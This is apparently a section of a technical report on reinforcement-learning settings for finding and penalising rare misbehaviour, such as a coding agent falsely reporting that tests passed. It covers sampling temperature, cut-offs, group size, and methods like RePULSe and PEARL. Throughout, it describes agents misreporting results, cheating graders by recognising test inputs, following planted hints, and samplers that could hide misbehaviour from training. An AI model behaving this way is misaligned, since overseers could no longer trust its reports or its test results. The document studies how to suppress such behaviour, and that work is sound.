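The number of false test reports that a training run can penalise depends on both the model and the sampling settings. Temperature alone can change this number a hundredfold, and a cut-off on unlikely tokens can reduce it to zero. Group size doesn't change how many false reports appear in a given number of episodes, but it affects how strongly training penalises them and what happens to outputs that a group doesn't include.

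### What temperature does to a rare choice

Suppose the agent's report turns false at a single token, where the agent picks the false continuation 1 time in 1,000 and the honest one otherwise. Dividing the logits by a temperature T divides the log-odds by T, so

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

At temperature 1, the chance of the false continuation is 1 in 1,000. It rises to about 1 in 100 at temperature 1.5 and about 3 in 100 at 2. At 0.6 it falls to 1 in 100,000, so a developer needs 100 times as many episodes as at temperature 1 to see the same number of cases.

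This calculation overstates the benefit of a high temperature when the behaviour takes more than one unlikely choice. If a false report takes five choices in a row, each with a probability of 25%, its overall rate is again about 1 in 1,000. At temperature 1.5, each choice rises only to 32%, and the false report occurs in 0.36% of episodes, a less than fourfold increase compared with tenfold for the single choice.

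A high temperature also makes every other unlikely token more likely, including thousands that make no sense in context. Say that at each position there are 10,000 such stray tokens, each with a probability of 1 in a billion at temperature 1. For a report of 1,000 tokens, the two effects compare as follows:

| Temperature | False continuation at the deciding token | Stray token at a given position | Report has no stray token |
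|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.001% | practically zero | practically 100% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 99% |
| 1.2 | 0.32% | 0.03% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 0.98% | 0.98% | 0.005% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 23% | practically zero |

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 increases the share of episodes with a false report and no stray tokens from 0.10% to 0.23%. At 1.5, the share falls to about 1 in 2 million. These numbers are made up, and a real model can often recover from one odd token, but the useful range of temperatures is still narrow because higher temperatures produce more stray tokens. Longer episodes narrow the range further, and an agent's episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Penalising a false report in the middle of gibberish may also do little to reduce the fluent ones that users see.

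### Cut-offs that hide a behaviour

Developers often suppress unlikely tokens with a cut-off, such as the top-p limit of 95% used in the pass@k comparisons. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and min-p sampling drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

A cut-off can remove the first token of a false report along with stray tokens. In the two-option example, the honest continuation has a probability of 99.9%, so top-p sampling at 0.95 never draws the false one unless the temperature is above about 2.3. The example run of 2,048,000 episodes would therefore contain no false reports, instead of about 2,000. If a user later runs the model at temperature 1 without a cut-off, the agent will still give a false report 1 time in 1,000, as it did before training. Top-k sampling would keep the false continuation here, because it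 is the second most likely token, but would drop it if k or more harmless wordings ranked above it.

If the cut-off applies wherever the model is used, the behaviour it hides will not appear. But a developer who releases the model's weights, or lets customers choose their own sampling settings, should train with a very loose cut-off or none.

### Drawing at one temperature and updating at another

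The log-probabilities in the update also depend on the temperature. Training software can draw episodes at temperature 1.5 and then compute the update as if it had drawn them at temperature 1. For the single-token false report, with the advantage held fixed, the treatment of this mismatch makes a large difference:

| How the update treats an episode drawn at 1.5 | Effect of each penalised sample | Average progress compared with drawing at 1 |
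|---|---|---|
| Uses probabilities at 1.5 | about two thirds | 6.5 times |
| Uses probabilities at 1 and ignores the mismatch | full | 10 times |
| Weights the sample by its probability at 1 ÷ probability at 1.5 | one tenth | the same |
| Applies that weight and then clips | none | none |

With weighting, the tenfold increase in samples and the tenfold reduction in weight cancel out, so progress becomes steadier but no faster on average. Clipping makes this worse. A weight of one tenth counts as a fall of 90%, well past the usual limit of 20%, so the false report has no effect on the model even though the grader caught it.

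Ignoring the mismatch looks best in the table only because the table covers a single token. Across a whole episode, an update that ignores it no longer follows the gradient of expected reward at either temperature. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model was more stable and gave better answers when the update used the sampling temperatures rather than a fixed base temperature. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, avoid the problem by storing each token's temperature and dividing the logits by it again during the update.

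A developer who reports a reduction also has to state the temperature at which they measured it. In the two-option case, a tenfold fall at temperature 1.5 corresponds to a 32-fold fall at temperature 1, because the log-odds moves 1.5 times as much at temperature 1 as at 1.5. A tenfold fall at temperature 0.6 corresponds to only a fourfold fall at temperature 1.

### What the training experiments found

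Five reports compare training temperatures directly: *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025), *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

| Report | Model size and training task | Temperatures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
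| Hou and colleagues | 14 billion, mathematics | 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | AIME accuracy of 19.1%, 29.0%, 29.3% and 24.3% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion, mathematics | 0.6, 1.0 | Slow learning and then stagnation at 0.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 billion, mathematics | 0.6, 0.85, 1.0 | AIME 2025 accuracy of 52.4%, 56.8% and 56.7%, up from 48.4% |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5 billion, mixed tasks | 0.6, 1.2 | Falling reward at 0.6 early on; 1.2 better both early and late |
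| Wang and colleagues | 8 billion, programming | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | Higher temperatures more accurate but less stable |

The lowest temperature did worst in all five. The usual explanation is **entropy collapse**, in which the model becomes nearly certain of every next token. The episodes in a group are then almost alike, so there is little to compare and training stalls. In the experiment by He and colleagues, entropy at temperature 0.6 either started very low or fell close to zero within about 100 steps.

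Hou and colleagues found that training at a temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps, while Liu and colleagues got their best results at 0.85. The starting models differ in how widely they spread probability across tokens, so the same temperature produces different amounts of variety. Based on a few trials with one family of models, Liu and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the temperature that gives an average entropy per token of about 0.3, measured after dividing the logits by the temperature. In their run at temperature 0.6, entropy started at about 0.15 and stayed below 0.2. At 1.0, it started at about 0.4 but fell to 0.22, perhaps because early rewards were lower.

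Sampling cut-offs may also explain part of the disagreement. Hou and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95 in every run, which removes most stray tokens and so probably makes higher temperatures tolerable. Even so, they had to give a reward of −1 to repetitive, overlong or garbled text to keep training from collapsing. Adding a min-p cut-off of 0.05 at temperature 1.2 lowered AIME accuracy from 29.3% to 11.5% as the model repeated itself.

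All five reports measure accuracy or reward on the training task or similar ones. None measures how often a rare unwanted behaviour appears during training or how quickly it declines. The best temperature for learning mathematics may not be the one that produces the most false reports. For studying rare behaviours, the results are mainly useful for setting outer limits on temperature, since training tends to stall at 0.6 and can become unstable somewhere above 1, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues and *Scaling Up RL* also tested their trained models at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, which would hide the 1-in-1,000 choice.

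### Entropy collapse can look like success

If training makes the model more certain of everything, rare behaviour becomes rarer even if it has never been penalised. Multiplying all logits by 1.5 turns a chance of 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in 32,000 at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature 1.5 restores the original rate exactly. A developer who sees the count of false reports fall along with entropy should therefore sample some episodes at a higher temperature before crediting the penalties for the drop.

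*Scaling Up RL* found that a higher sampling temperature only delays entropy collapse; entropy still fell throughout training. Three remedies worked better in that report: a small KL penalty, an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy gets too low, and a higher limit on how much one batch can raise a token's probability, which lets unlikely but successful tokens gain more.

These remedies need careful tuning. He and colleagues tried five fixed weights for an entropy bonus. The smallest, 0.0001, did not stop entropy from collapsing, and the other four, from 0.0005 to 0.01, eventually made entropy rise sharply until the model broke down. Changing only the set of mathematics problems could turn a steady fall in entropy into a steady rise. They settled on an adjustable bonus that keeps entropy above 0.2. Entropy also collapsed much faster with two or four updates on each batch of episodes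 than with one.

An entropy bonus and a KL penalty each keep the rate of an unwanted behaviour from falling below some level, a drawback that these experiments don't measure. A developer might use either one to keep false reports appearing while there are still many to penalise, then reduce it towards the end of training.

All of these settings affect sampling from outside the model, but a model may itself keep exploration low during training, as Jang and colleagues (April 2026) discuss.

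### Mixed and learned temperatures

A developer can use several temperatures at once instead of searching for the best one. Zhuang and colleagues sampled each prompt's episodes at a mixture of temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4. On a set of mathematics problems, the mixture matched the fastest single temperature until it overtook it at step 95. Mixing temperature 1.0 with four values between 1.8 and 2.1 did as well as 1.0 alone. With values around 3, accuracy was still 51%, compared with 56%, so a few coherent episodes seem to be enough for training to work even when most are very noisy.

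Mixing temperatures within a group can help find rare behaviour, but it can also weaken the penalty. Suppose that in a group of eight, four high-temperature episodes are nonsense and earn 0, three honest episodes earn 1 and one false report earns 0. The false report's advantage is −0.77, the same as for the nonsense, whereas it would be −2.65 if the other seven episodes were honest. Comparing each episode only with others sampled at the same temperature would avoid this, but would make the groups smaller.

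Zhuang and colleagues also varied the temperature within an episode, raising it at tokens where the model was uncertain. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.0% to 23.5%, but the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 51.7% to 40.5%. The method is poorly suited to sampling false reports, because when the agent is 99.9% likely to continue honestly, the entropy at that token is only about 0.008, and the method would give it the lower temperature.

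Zhou and colleagues added a small network that reads the model's internal state at each token and either keeps the current temperature or picks a new one. The same reward trains both the network and the model. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over six mathematics tests was 40.9%, compared with 39.6% for the best fixed temperature. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose more, from 68.4% to 73.5%. However, the network can also earn reward by choosing low temperatures wherever a penalty is likely. It could learn to prevent false reports during sampling while leaving the underlying model just as prone to them. Training a sampler to find bad outputs reverses this incentive.

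### Group size and the answers a group misses

Group size determines which alternatives training can compare on each prompt. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied what happens to rare correct answers that a group fails to include. Let μ be the chance that an episode is correct, and τ the chance that it belongs to some rare subset of the correct answers, such as an unusual method of proof. A group changes the model only if it contains both correct and incorrect answers. To find the chance that a group of N does so and yet misses the rare subset:

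1. The chance that no episode belongs to the rare subset is (1 − τ)^N.
2. This includes groups in which every answer is correct but none is rare, with probability (μ − τ)^N. They produce no update, so subtract them.
3. It also includes groups in which every answer is wrong, with probability (1 − μ)^N. Subtract those too.

The result is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, this gives:

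| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 128 | 28% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

Groups of two often produce no update because both answers are right or both are wrong. Groups of 512 nearly always include a rare answer. At sizes in between, most updates reward common correct answers and leave out rare correct ones. The rare ones then lose probability, and Plyusov and colleagues show that this can happen even while the total probability of a correct answer rises.

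In a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct answer grew at every group size. However, some individual correct answers became less likely. The correct answers that did not become less likely held a high share of the initial probability of correct answers with small groups and with groups of 131,072, but that share fell sharply at sizes in between.

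They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with different group sizes and averaged the results over six tests:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| Group size 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| Group size 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| Group size 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| Group size 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| Group size 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
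| F-GRPO, group size 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

The dip at 8 fits the formula. F-GRPO, the method the paper proposes, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share correct)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. A group with seven correct answers out of eight then keeps 35% of its weight, while a group with one keeps 94%. With this change, groups of 8 performed about as well as ordinary groups of 32, using a quarter of the episodes. Across nine combinations of model and algorithm, F-GRPO raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 3.9 percentage points.

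The formula can't be the whole explanation. In a maze task where each prompt had exactly one correct path, F-GRPO also reduced the loss of solutions over many attempts. There was no rarer correct path for a group to miss, so some of the loss must come from training on one maze worsening the answers to others. In the mathematics experiment, lowering the learning rate alone also recovered most of the loss, reaching 69.2% within 256 attempts.

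### Rare cheats and penalised behaviour

Plyusov and colleagues studied only answers that deserve their reward, but the formula also applies to a cheat that the grader accepts. Suppose the agent sometimes passes the tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs. If half its episodes pass and 1% cheat, 92% of groups of eight reward honest solutions and contain no cheat. Training on these groups makes the cheat rarer, for the same reason it would make an unusual proof rarer. Anything that protects rare correct answers, including very large groups, also protects rare cheats.

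The result reverses when the agent can rarely solve the task honestly. If 0.1% of attempts succeed honestly and 1% succeed by cheating, μ is 1.1%. Only 8.5% of groups of eight then produce an update, and 91% of those contain a cheat. A cheat that is the only success in its group gets an advantage of +2.65. F-GRPO would barely change this advantage, since it reduces the weight of groups with many successes. Developers worried about cheats should therefore look first at the hardest prompts, where a single success in a group of failures is worth checking by hand.

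For behaviour that the grader penalises, the rare subset belongs to the failures, and the chance of an update that misses it becomes

(1 − τ)^N − μ^N − (1 − μ − τ)^N

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the numbers are the same as before, but missing a false report only delays its penalty, whereas missing a rare correct answer removes something useful. Until the false report is sampled, its probability falls slightly if the sampled episodes earn positive reward overall, but it can rise if most of them fail and each failure earns −1.

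If the grader marks down only false reports, then μ = 1 − τ and the formula gives zero. Every group without a false report has uniform rewards and doesn't change the model. There is then no coverage problem, and larger groups help mainly by penalising a lone false report more strongly.

### More prompts or more episodes per prompt

With 2,048 episodes per step, a developer could use 256 prompts with 8 episodes each or 32 prompts with 64 each. Both give the same expected number of false reports, but using fewer prompts concentrates them in fewer steps. In the timeout example, 1 prompt in 5,000 leads to a false report half the time. With 256 prompts per step, such a prompt appears about every 20 steps and produces four false reports on average. With 32 prompts per step, one appears about every 156 steps and produces an average of 32. When a behaviour's triggers are unknown, more prompts are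 better, because they make long gaps between occurrences less likely and cover more situations.

More episodes per prompt help when the agent nearly always misbehaves on a prompt. GRPO penalises a false report only if another episode in the group did better. If 95% of the episodes on a prompt are false reports, the chance that a false report's group contains a better episode is 5% in a group of 2, 30% in a group of 8 and 80% in a group of 32. If the agent misreports every time, no group size helps, and the developer needs either a baseline that doesn't come from the same prompt or an honest episode from another source. As when estimating the rate, the developer can first search across many prompts, then use larger groups on those where false reports turn up.

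None of these experiments compares more prompts with larger groups at a fixed budget. He and colleagues raised the number of prompts per step from 16 to 64 and, separately, the group size from 4 to 16, adding processors each time. Both changes improved test results in about the same training time, and neither had much effect on entropy. Hou and colleagues also got better results with more answers per prompt, up to 64. Liu and colleagues found that adding prompts helped more than adding answers per prompt, but they trained by imitation and compared only seven datasets.

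Training time may grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Generating episodes took 72% of the training time for the largest model that He and colleagues trained. Using eight times as many processors for the same 1,024 responses cut generation time only from 375 to 205 seconds, because every step had to wait for the longest response. Spare processors can therefore generate more episodes during that wait.

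The choice of prompts can cancel the benefits of these controls. Developers often drop prompts on which every sampled answer succeeds or every one fails, since those produce no update. Before training a 7-billion-parameter model, He et al. removed the 32% of their mathematics problems that the model had solved in all 16 attempts. If the coding agent makes a false report once in 1,000 episodes on an easy prompt, 16 attempts will include no false reports 98% of the time, and the filter will discard the prompt. Yet a false report would stand out most on easy prompts, because the other episodes in its group would all earn full reward. Developers who filter by difficulty should keep a random share of the easy prompts.

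## Producing the behaviour deliberately so that it can be penalised

Changing the sampling settings can make false test reports several times more common, but settings extreme enough to make them a thousand times more common would usually turn the reports into gibberish. A developer who needs more cases can produce them deliberately by choosing prompts on which the agent often misreports, starting episodes part-way through a bad one, or training a second model to write bad outputs. A related approach gives extra weight to the worst episodes that ordinary sampling finds.

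### What a higher rate saves

When 1 episode in 10,000 contains a false report, each penalised sample takes 10,000 episodes on average. When 1 in 10 does, it takes 10. In the two-outcome model with s = 0.1, lowering the natural rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million takes 46 penalised samples. The number of episodes depends on how the developer gets them:

| Source of the false reports | Episodes needed |
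|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 9.9 million |
| A fixed method that starts at 1 in 10 | 9,000 |
| A method that stays at 1 in 10 | 460 |

The fixed method might be a leading prompt that multiplies the odds of a false report by 1,111. The penalties also reduce false reports under that prompt, so by the end of training the agent makes only one in about 900 prompted episodes. To keep the rate at 1 in 10, the developer has to keep finding stronger prompts or use a method that adapts to the agent.

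The last two rows assume that penalising a deliberately produced false report lowers the natural rate as much as penalising a natural one. If the effect is only a hundredth as large, the number of episodes needed rises from 460 to 46,000, which is still far below 9.9 million. It reaches 9.9 million only if the effect is about 1/21,500 as large.

### Choosing prompts and weighting the worst episodes

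Choosing prompts works best when the behaviour is concentrated in a particular group of prompts. In the timeout example, the agent misreports half the time on the affected prompts. If the developer takes one training prompt in five from this group, the overall rate rises to 1 in 10. Each false report is still one that the agent would give in ordinary use.

No existing prompts produce a diffuse behaviour often, so the developer has to make some that do, for example by adding an instruction that presses the agent to report success. Red-teaming automates this, often by training another model to write prompts that bring out bad answers. But the added pressure makes these prompts different from the ones on which the agent usually misreports.

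Training can give more weight to the worst episodes without new prompts. One family of methods maximises **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), the average reward of the worst few per cent of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues point out that the simple version wastes nearly all its samples. If the example run of 2,048,000 episodes trained only on the worst 0.01%, it would use 205 episodes and discard the rest. The worst 1% would contain 20,480 episodes, but if only 205 of them were false reports, most of the others would be ordinary failures.

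Another option is to change the reward, for example by subtracting e^(−r) from every reward r. An episode that scores 5 then loses less than 0.01, while one that scores −5 loses 148. This can strengthen each penalty, but it doesn't make false reports appear more often. Zhao and colleagues note that it also tends to lower average performance. GRPO may also cancel the extra penalty when it rescales the rewards.

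### RePULSe trains a second model to write bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues designed RePULSe, the method that kept improving in the two-token experiment, to supply bad outputs throughout training. It uses a second language model, the proposal model, which can start as a copy of the main one. The proposal model learns to imitate a target distribution:

target probability of an output ∝ p(output | prompt) × e^(−β × r)

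The first factor is larger for outputs that the main model is likely to produce. The second is larger for outputs with low rewards, and a larger β strengthens this effect. Suppose an honest report gets a reward of 1, a false one gets 0, and β is 7. The target then multiplies the odds of a false report by e^7, or about 1,100, which raises the rate of false reports from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10.

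Each training step goes as follows:

1. The proposal model writes several outputs for each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The software gives each output the **importance weight** p × e^(−βr) ÷ q, where p and q are the probabilities of that output under the main and proposal models. It then rescales the weights for each prompt to sum to one.
3. The software uses the weighted outputs to move the proposal model closer to the target.
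4. The main model writes its own outputs, from which REINFORCE computes the usual update.
5. The main model receives this update plus an added one, which lowers the log-probability of the proposal model's outputs in proportion to their weights. A setting α controls the strength of the added update.

The weights correct for a proposal model that has not matched its target. If the target contains false reports 1 time in 10 but the proposal model writes them half the time, each false report gets about a ninth of the weight of an honest one. The added update then lowers the probability of honest reports as well, but in the two-outcome model this barely matters, because an honest report is already almost certain.

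Zhao and colleagues trained the proposal model with a loss that penalises it for missing any part of the target, because a proposal model that produced only one kind of misreporting would leave the others unpenalised. The target changes with the main model, so the search shifts to whichever bad outputs the main model is still likely to produce. In limited tests, a target based on the original model worked less well.

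With β = 7 and α = 0.1, when the natural rate of false reports is 1 in 10,000, the added loss lowers their log-odds about 100 times as fast as the usual update, if both follow their exact gradients. The slowdown returns as the natural rate falls. At 1 in a million, false reports make up only about 1 in 900 of the target, so RePULSe behaves like the fixed method in the first table. A larger β postpones the slowdown.

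In theory, a target containing only outputs below a reward threshold would avoid the slowdown, because every output in it would be bad, however rare such outputs had become. Zhao and colleagues tried this, and it did worse. They suspect that such a target gives the proposal model no training signal when none of its samples falls below the threshold. The exponential target always favours the output with the lower reward, so the proposal model can move gradually from mildly bad outputs to very bad ones.

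The RePULSe paper also tried applying REINFORCE to the bad outputs, with their average reward as the baseline. Bad outputs that scored above this average had positive advantages, and the main model soon learned to write outputs that were bad but not the worst. GRPO can have the same problem on any group made up entirely of deliberately produced failures. If three false reports earn −1 and a slightly vaguer one earns −0.5, the vaguer one gets an advantage of +1.73. RePULSe avoids this because its added loss only ever lowers the probability of outputs.

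### Results on two small models

Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe on SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with answers of up to 20 tokens, and on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with answers of up to 100. They trained both on a mixture of 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. An answer counted as bad if a reward model scored it below −5 for SmolLM or below −7 for Llama. They set these thresholds low so that most answers below them were plainly harmful, though this missed some milder harmful answers.

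They varied the settings of each method and plotted the average return (reward minus the KL penalty) against the share of bad answers to new prompts. For Llama, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the two than the other methods. For SmolLM it did so only where bad answers were rarest, which is the range a developer removing rare behaviour would be aiming for. The other methods included versions of REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that searched for bad outputs with the main model instead of a separate one.

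Zhao and colleagues show that when the main model is its own proposal model, the added loss is equivalent to subtracting a prompt-dependent multiple of e^(−βr) from each reward. RePULSe's advantage over this version therefore comes from finding more bad outputs and not just from penalising them more heavily.

As in the two-token experiment, every method drew the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. When every method made the same number of updates, RePULSe's lead was larger, but it used about twice as much computation.

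Bad answers were rare in these experiments, but not extremely rare. As an additional measure, Zhao and colleagues looked at the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's answers and the worst 0.3% of Llama's, shares chosen to roughly match the reward thresholds. This suggests bad-answer rates of about 1 in 10,000 for SmolLM and 1 in 300 for Llama. They tested each trained SmolLM on 50,000 answers, which would contain about five bad ones at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Averaging over ten training runs makes the comparison more reliable, but the experiments did not test rates near 1 in a million.

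They also attacked the models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that searches for a string of odd tokens to make a model answer a harmful request. RePULSe seemed to reduce the share of successful attacks, but the test used only ten requests.

The equal-sample result depends on the main model having little left to gain from ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues used strong KL penalties so that training would nearly finish on their limited hardware. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat other methods that made two passes through the prompts, but it was far behind the same methods after four passes. They expect RePULSe to outperform them if training continues long enough, but lacked the computing power to test this.

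Their other main concern is that a well-trained model may rarely produce anything bad, which leaves the proposal model little to learn from. The SmolLM experiment drew 250 outputs per step from the proposal model. At that rate, if the proposal model starts as a copy of a coding agent that misreports once in 10,000 episodes, its first false report will take about 40 steps. Until then, a reward that only distinguishes true reports from false ones gives it no guidance towards misreporting. A graded reward that also marks down exaggeration and omission would provide some.

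Training also makes the proposal model itself harmful. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do significant damage if someone stole or released it.

### PEARL starts from the middle of bad episodes

An agent's false report may depend on a situation that takes most of a long episode to develop. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, introduce a method that starts training from such situations. (This is a different He from the one behind the Skywork report.) They call it PEARL, for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, and it works as follows:

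1. Sample many responses from a model that shows the behaviour, and keep those that a judge flags as bad.
2. Optionally, train the model briefly to imitate good responses.
3. At each step of reinforcement learning, give the model every prompt in its ordinary form and also with the opening part of a stored bad response, cut off at a random depth.
4. Let the model write several continuations from each starting point, and score only the new text.
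5. Compute advantages separately for each starting point, and update the model only on the new tokens.

*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier draft of the paper by He, Jiang and colleagues, gives typical settings. They sampled 50 responses per prompt to build the store, then trained with two cut-off openings per prompt and four continuations from each starting point.

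PEARL computes advantages separately for each starting point, so that easy starts don't weaken the training signal from hard ones. Suppose all four continuations from the ordinary prompt are good and earn +1, while only one of four from a bad opening is good and the others earn −1. If all eight were grouped together, every good continuation would get an advantage of +0.77. PEARL instead drops the first group, because its rewards are all equal, and gives the one good continuation in the second an advantage of +1.73.

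For the coding agent, a developer could store an episode in which the tests timed out and the agent then claimed success. The developer could cut the episode just after the timeout and have the agent continue from there, a situation in which it misreports half the time. If the agent decides what to report 500 tokens before the end of a 20,000-token episode, 97.5% of random cuts fall before that point, often long before the timeout. Training from a cut after the agent has written "All tests passed" teaches it to take back a false claim, which is useful but different from teaching it not to make one.

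The developer also has to collect the false reports for the store. Collecting 100 from an agent that produces them in 1 in 10,000 episodes takes about a million episodes, though the developer can then reuse each report by cutting it at different points. An earlier version of the agent with a rate of 1% would supply 100 in about 10,000 episodes.

### How PEARL compares on hint-following

He and colleagues tested PEARL on models that they had trained to cheat. Each question had several options, and a planted hint pointed to a wrong one, for example by claiming that a senior researcher had endorsed it. The exploit rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the hint but changes to the hinted wrong answer when the hint is there. The results are averages over three training runs, except for the first two rows:

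| Model or method | GPT-OSS-20B exploit rate | Correct without hint | Correct with hint | Qwen3-4B exploit rate | Correct without hint | Correct with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training to cheat | 26.1% | 57.5% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| After training to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 46.8% | 9.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 57.2% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
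| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 1.3% |
| GRPO after fine-tuning | 7.2% | 56.0% | 48.6% | 1.3% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning here means training the model to imitate correct reasoning on questions with hints. Gradient ascent trains the model away from examples of cheating while still training it to imitate normal answers. On Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent has the lowest exploit rate in the table, but the resulting model gets almost every question with a hint wrong, so a low exploit rate alone doesn't show that the training worked.

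Plain GRPO collapsed on Qwen3-4B. The model kept following hints, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell by almost half. He et al. attribute this to a lack of useful contrast within groups. The cheating model answered only 9.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so about two thirds of groups of four would contain no correct answer to reward. Briefly fine-tuning the model before GRPO prevented the collapse but left it less accurate than fine-tuning alone. PEARL avoided the collapse without this initial fine-tuning.

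PEARL has the best balance of results on both models, but the differences are small in absolute terms. The test had 200 questions, so PEARL's 2.0% on GPT-OSS-20B is about two questions per run, and the 5.9% for fine-tuning is about seven. PEARL also generated up to three times as many responses per prompt as GRPO. Their rewards may also have differed. In the earlier draft, PEARL ignored wrong answers that didn't match the hint, while GRPO penalised them less than wrong answers that did, which could reward a random wrong answer when the other responses in its group followed the hint.

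Starting from bad openings does not seem to be enough by itself. He and colleagues also trained models to imitate a correction after a cut-off bad response. The resulting exploit rates were 8.4% and 4.7%, slightly worse than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

Another experiment compared PEARL with GRPO at an equal number of responses, using a different model, which gave harmful answers to everyday questions after training on insecure code. About one answer in 800 was still harmful after PEARL, and about four in 800 after GRPO. These counts are too small to show that one method works better. The stronger argument for PEARL concerns whether the behaviour returns after further training.

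None of these tests involved a rare behaviour. The models cheated on about 70% of the relevant questions at the start, and a test of this size cannot measure rates far below 1%. He et al. leave harder-to-elicit behaviours to future work. They also note that the store contains only the failures that one model produced.

### When produced cases differ from natural ones

Producing cases deliberately helps little if they are the wrong kind. RePULSe's proposal models learned to give harmful answers to harmful requests, but their answers to harmless requests tended towards nonsense. When asked how to unblock a drain with a plunger, the Llama proposal model listed a caulk gun among the tools. The proposal model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores low, and these answers do score low, but penalising them may do nothing to reduce the failures that users see.

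Penalising even a realistic false report may teach the agent the wrong lesson if an unusual prompt produced it. Suppose the developer adds "The manager needs to see a pass" to the instructions, and the agent then makes a false report in 1 episode in 10. The penalties might teach it to distrust that sentence instead of reporting test results honestly. If each penalty lowers the log-odds of a false report only a tenth as much when the sentence is absent as when it is present, the effect on normal episodes is small. A hundredfold drop in the odds with the sentence would reduce the rate without it only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 16,000.

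Cut-off openings have a similar problem. PEARL does not update the model on the stored tokens, so it changes what the agent does after a bad opening but does not directly change how often the agent produces one. If the stored openings contain phrases that the current agent would never write, the agent may also learn to recover only after those phrases.

The developer can check for this by keeping some natural false reports out of training and computing their log-probability under the agent before and after training. Each measurement takes one pass through each episode and doesn't require waiting for new cases. If the log-probability barely falls while the deliberately produced behaviour disappears, the penalty has suppressed the behaviour mainly when it is produced by that method.

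Producing cases deliberately also changes what training rewards. Suppose the agent could add "some tests may have failed" to every report. This lowers the reward by 0.05 when the report was honest anyway and avoids the full penalty of 1 when it would have been false. At the natural rate of 1 false report in 10,000 episodes, the habit loses 0.05 per episode and gains 0.0001, so training discourages it. If 1 episode in 10 contains a false report, the habit loses 0.045 and gains 0.1, so training encourages it. Users would then get a needless warning on almost every report.

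### What importance weighting corrects

Importance sampling corrects a measured rate by weighting each sample by its natural probability divided by its probability under deliberate production. The same weights can also restore the original training objective. If deliberate production raises the rate of false reports from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, each false report gets a weight of 0.001 and each honest one about 1.11. With these weights, the warning habit loses more reward than it gains, as it did before the rate was raised.

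These weights cancel the gain in average speed, as they do for episodes drawn at a higher temperature, so producing the behaviour deliberately only makes progress steadier. A batch of 1,000 natural episodes contains 0.1 false reports on average, so it usually misses the behaviour and occasionally overstates it at least tenfold. A batch of 1,000 produced episodes contains about 100, so the standard error of their total effect is about 9.5%. Because this estimate is so steady, the developer can safely increase the penalty on false reports separately from the rest of the training.

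RePULSe does something close to this. Its weights correct for the difference between the proposal model and its target, but not for the difference between the target and natural sampling. The added loss therefore deliberately changes the objective, and α controls how much. Zhao and colleagues found that setting α too high lowered the average return, while setting it too low did little to reduce bad outputs. The best values were usually between 0.1 and 0.2.

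The cost of weighting is variance, which grows with the length of the text. The weight of an output is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of this ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weighted outputs are then worth only a fraction of the same number of unweighted ones:

| Length of output | Effective share of the samples |
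|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 82% |
| 100 tokens | 37% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 in 22,000 |

Such weights are still usable for outputs of 20 or 100 tokens, the lengths in the RePULSe experiments. At 1,000 tokens, one output usually gets nearly all the weight, and the method would not work for a coding agent's full episode unless the two models were almost identical. RePULSe rescales the weights to sum to one, which keeps any single update from becoming very large but introduces a bias, especially with only four or five outputs per prompt.

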